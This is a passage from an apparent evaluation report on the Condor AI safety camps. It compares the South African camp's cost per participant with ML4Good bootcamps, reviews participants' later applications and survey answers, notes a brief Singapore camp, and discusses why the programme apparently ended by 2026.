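The higher figure removes most of the saving, and the missing grants more than account for the rest. The organisers had planned to spend about $62,200 on the camp itself, excluding grants. They spent about $4,200 more than that but took two extra participants, so the cost per participant was about $2,770, close to the planned $2,830. Medina's stated total would give about $2,540 per participant.

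The grants may have come out of another budget. If the organisers dropped them, they gave up one of their main ways to keep students interested.

ML4Good's bootcamps seem to have been cheaper, averaging about €1,500 a person (roughly $1,600 at late-2024 exchange rates). Carolina Oliveira told Gaspar that one of the cheapest cost €22,000 for 20 people over eight days, and the most expensive she mentioned cost about €40,000 for 26.

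Travel explains part of the gap, because Condor paid for flights, while Oliveira said that ML4Good capped its travel support at €180 a person. Excluding all travel costs from the South African figure still leaves about $2,310 per participant, more than 40% above ML4Good's average. The South African camp was also at least a day shorter than the ML4Good courses with published lengths.

The comparison may understate Condor's relative cost. Oliveira said that pay for teachers and assistants was ML4Good's largest cost, whereas Medina's list includes local contractors and speakers but no salaries for Condor's permanent staff. Condor's format was more expensive to run because it planned for 13 speakers, volunteers and organisers to serve 22 students, while an ML4Good bootcamp could manage with a teacher and two to four assistants. Whether the extra cost was worthwhile depends on whether meeting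 so many people in the field changed what students did next.

### What the participants did next

Medina posted the results within about five months of the camp. Of the 24 participants, eight had applied for entry-level positions. All eight had passed the first screening, and two had reached later stages. Six participants were working on the first AI safety groups at two South African universities, four at Witwatersrand and two at Stellenbosch. Two participants (8%) had helped with evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI systems.

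These measures are better than the ones from Brazil. A third of the South African group had applied for relevant opportunities before six months had passed, the early end of the organisers' target. Between eight and 16 participants had done at least one of the three things, depending on how many did more than one. Medina did not report that anyone had won a position, but some applications may still have been open. The organisers did not publish a later count, so it is unclear whether the other participants went on to apply or whether the two university groups lasted.

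Jaco du Toit, a computer scientist from Cape Town, was probably one of the two people who worked on the evaluations. He says he attended the camp in November 2024 and helped build new tests of AI agents from January to March 2025 for the institute's bounty programme, which rewarded outside teams for such tests. Leo Hyams, the founder of AI Safety Cape Town (now AI Safety South Africa), led a team of four that completed four bounties, according to the group's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. In March du Toit joined Hyams on a project about early signs of dangerous capabilities in AI agents. He was still working on the subject at the end of the year, and was due to speak at the group's *Community Update & Lightning Talks* (2025) about cheaper ways to test whether agents can copy themselves and adapt.

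Du Toit is the clearest public example of a Condor participant who went on to do technical safety research, but his case is weak evidence that the camp changed his path. He had begun BlueDot Impact's alignment course in September 2024, two months before the camp, and already had a master's degree in computer science with a thesis on language models, so he would very likely have gone further into the field anyway. The camp may have helped by introducing him to Hyams's group, though he does not say how they met.

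### Less worry about knowledge, more about money

The organisers also asked participants before and after the camp what might keep them out of AI safety. The number worried about their lack of knowledge fell from 15 to eight, the number worried about having too few contacts fell from 11 to nine, and the number unsure about career paths fell from 11 to eight. The number worried about funding rose from five to ten. Medina's percentages imply 25 answers each time, one more than the number of participants, so an organiser or another non-participant may have answered too.

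Participants were almost certain to worry less about their knowledge after seven days of lectures, and feeling that they knew enough does not mean that they did. The rise in worry about funding, which went from the least common of these four worries to the most common, is more interesting because nothing about the camp would obviously have caused it. Participants could name several worries, so they could add one without dropping another.

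The participants may simply have been better informed. People who do not yet know what work in a field involves have little reason to ask who would pay them to do it. After a week with people who did the work, some had probably learned how much of it depended on short fellowships and grants. Medina also reported a 12% increase in AI safety career goals, which is three people if the figure is based on the same 25 answers. Anyone newly considering such a career would have had more reason to think about money.

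In that case, the answers would be a good sign about the teaching, but not about the students' prospects. A graduate under the family pressures that Araujo had described may understand AI safety well and still take the first steady job. If all 24 had shared the planned grants equally, each would have received only about $330, which is enough for a small project but not for a change of career.

Participants liked the camp, rating it 4.71 out of five overall, and 83% said they would recommend it to friends. Only part of the group answered some of the questions. When asked how the camp compared with similar experiences for talented students, seven people gave it three out of five. Medina put them at 38.89% of the total, so 18 people answered. The average was 4.06, so if nobody scored it below three, eight people gave it five and three gave it four. Participants were therefore divided on whether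 the camp was better than the alternatives.

The number of answers must have varied between questions. The overall rating of 4.71 may come from everyone who attended, since 24 whole-number scores can produce that average and 18 cannot.

### Three days in Singapore

The next camp was for Southeast Asians aged 18 to 25. Its sign-up form, Condor Global Southeast Asia (2024), advertised a three-day career camp in Singapore on 17 to 19 December 2024. The camp would cover AI safety and AI governance, and the organisers would pay for travel and lodging.

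The camp appears to have taken place, but the only public confirmation is a speaker's biography in the announcement for AI Safety Diliman's *Intro to AI Safety Talk*. It describes Lexley Villasis as the camp's former head of outreach and refers to the camp as a past event in Singapore. The organisers have not published the number of participants, the cost or any results. At three days, the camp was less than half as long as the South African one, but flights would have cost about as much as for a longer stay, so each day of teaching was probably expensive.

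Villasis now leads AI Safety Diliman, a new group at the University of the Philippines. She helped run the Singapore camp and did not attend as a student, so her later work is little evidence of its effect on participants. The group's approach is still useful to compare with Condor's. In its introductory talk, the group starts from the fact that the Philippines imports AI systems built by foreign companies, and asks how such a country should govern them. It also mentions biased hiring systems and election deepfakes, the kind of present harm that critics accused existential risk programmes of ignoring.

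### The end of the programme

There is no public trace of a Condor camp after December 2024. The June 2026 survey of AI safety work in Latin America reported that both Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, had wound down. These had been the region's two best-known programmes. The survey gave no dates or reasons, and Condor's organisers do not seem to have announced the closure publicly.

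The organisation probably outlasted its last known camp by at least a few months. Medina posted the South African results in early 2025, and in other comments on Manifund she referred to her "own work at Condor Initiative". The University of Oxford's *The Securitisation of AI Safety Institutes* (2025), which announced a seminar on 5 June 2025, introduced Araujo as the Condor Initiative's co-founder and adviser and described its support for Brazilian students in the present tense. Speakers often leave old biographies unchanged, so this is weak evidence that the organisation was still active that summer. It came to an end at some point in the year and a half before June 2026.

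The programme may have ended for lack of money, since it depended on few funders and the South African appeal had found no new ones. It may also have been short of staff, because its small team had lost at least one member in 2024 while preparing camps on two new continents. Or the organisers may have decided their time was better spent elsewhere. No public evidence supports one of these explanations over the others.

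Programmes for undergraduates were also becoming harder to justify. Oliveira told Gaspar that ML4Good had begun to recruit people with work experience, partly because its board expected advanced AI sooner and wanted recruits who could contribute without doing several fellowships first. On that view, a camp for students still years from a job would be slow to produce contributors. It is not known whether Condor's organisers or funders shared ML4Good's reasoning.

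The local partner in South Africa continued its work, and in April 2026 it finished a three-month research fellowship for ten people on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* put the acceptance rate at about one in 100. The fellows came from several countries, including Brazil. Such a selective research programme does not replace an introductory one for students, but former Condor participants still had an organisation in Cape Town they could turn to.

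Latin America also had active groups in 2026, though the largest was in Argentina. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub had about 200 members, taught courses, and ran workshops where people reproduced recent safety research in code. Its members had published their own work, and it offered a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend, which partly addressed the funding problem the South African participants had raised. Brazil had AI Safety Brazil, which covered topics from bias to catastrophic risk, and CEGIA, which brought safety into debates about governance. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales researched the region from Spain. In Colombia, an organiser from AI Safety Colombia ran the Bogotá site of a hackathon by Apart Research, a group that holds short research competitions. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* reports that 14 of the 16 participants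 who answered a survey were trying to move into AI safety work, though the organiser advised readers not to take the figure too seriously. The organiser had relied on AI agents to build the website and do much of the administration, and would consider doing the work full time with funding.
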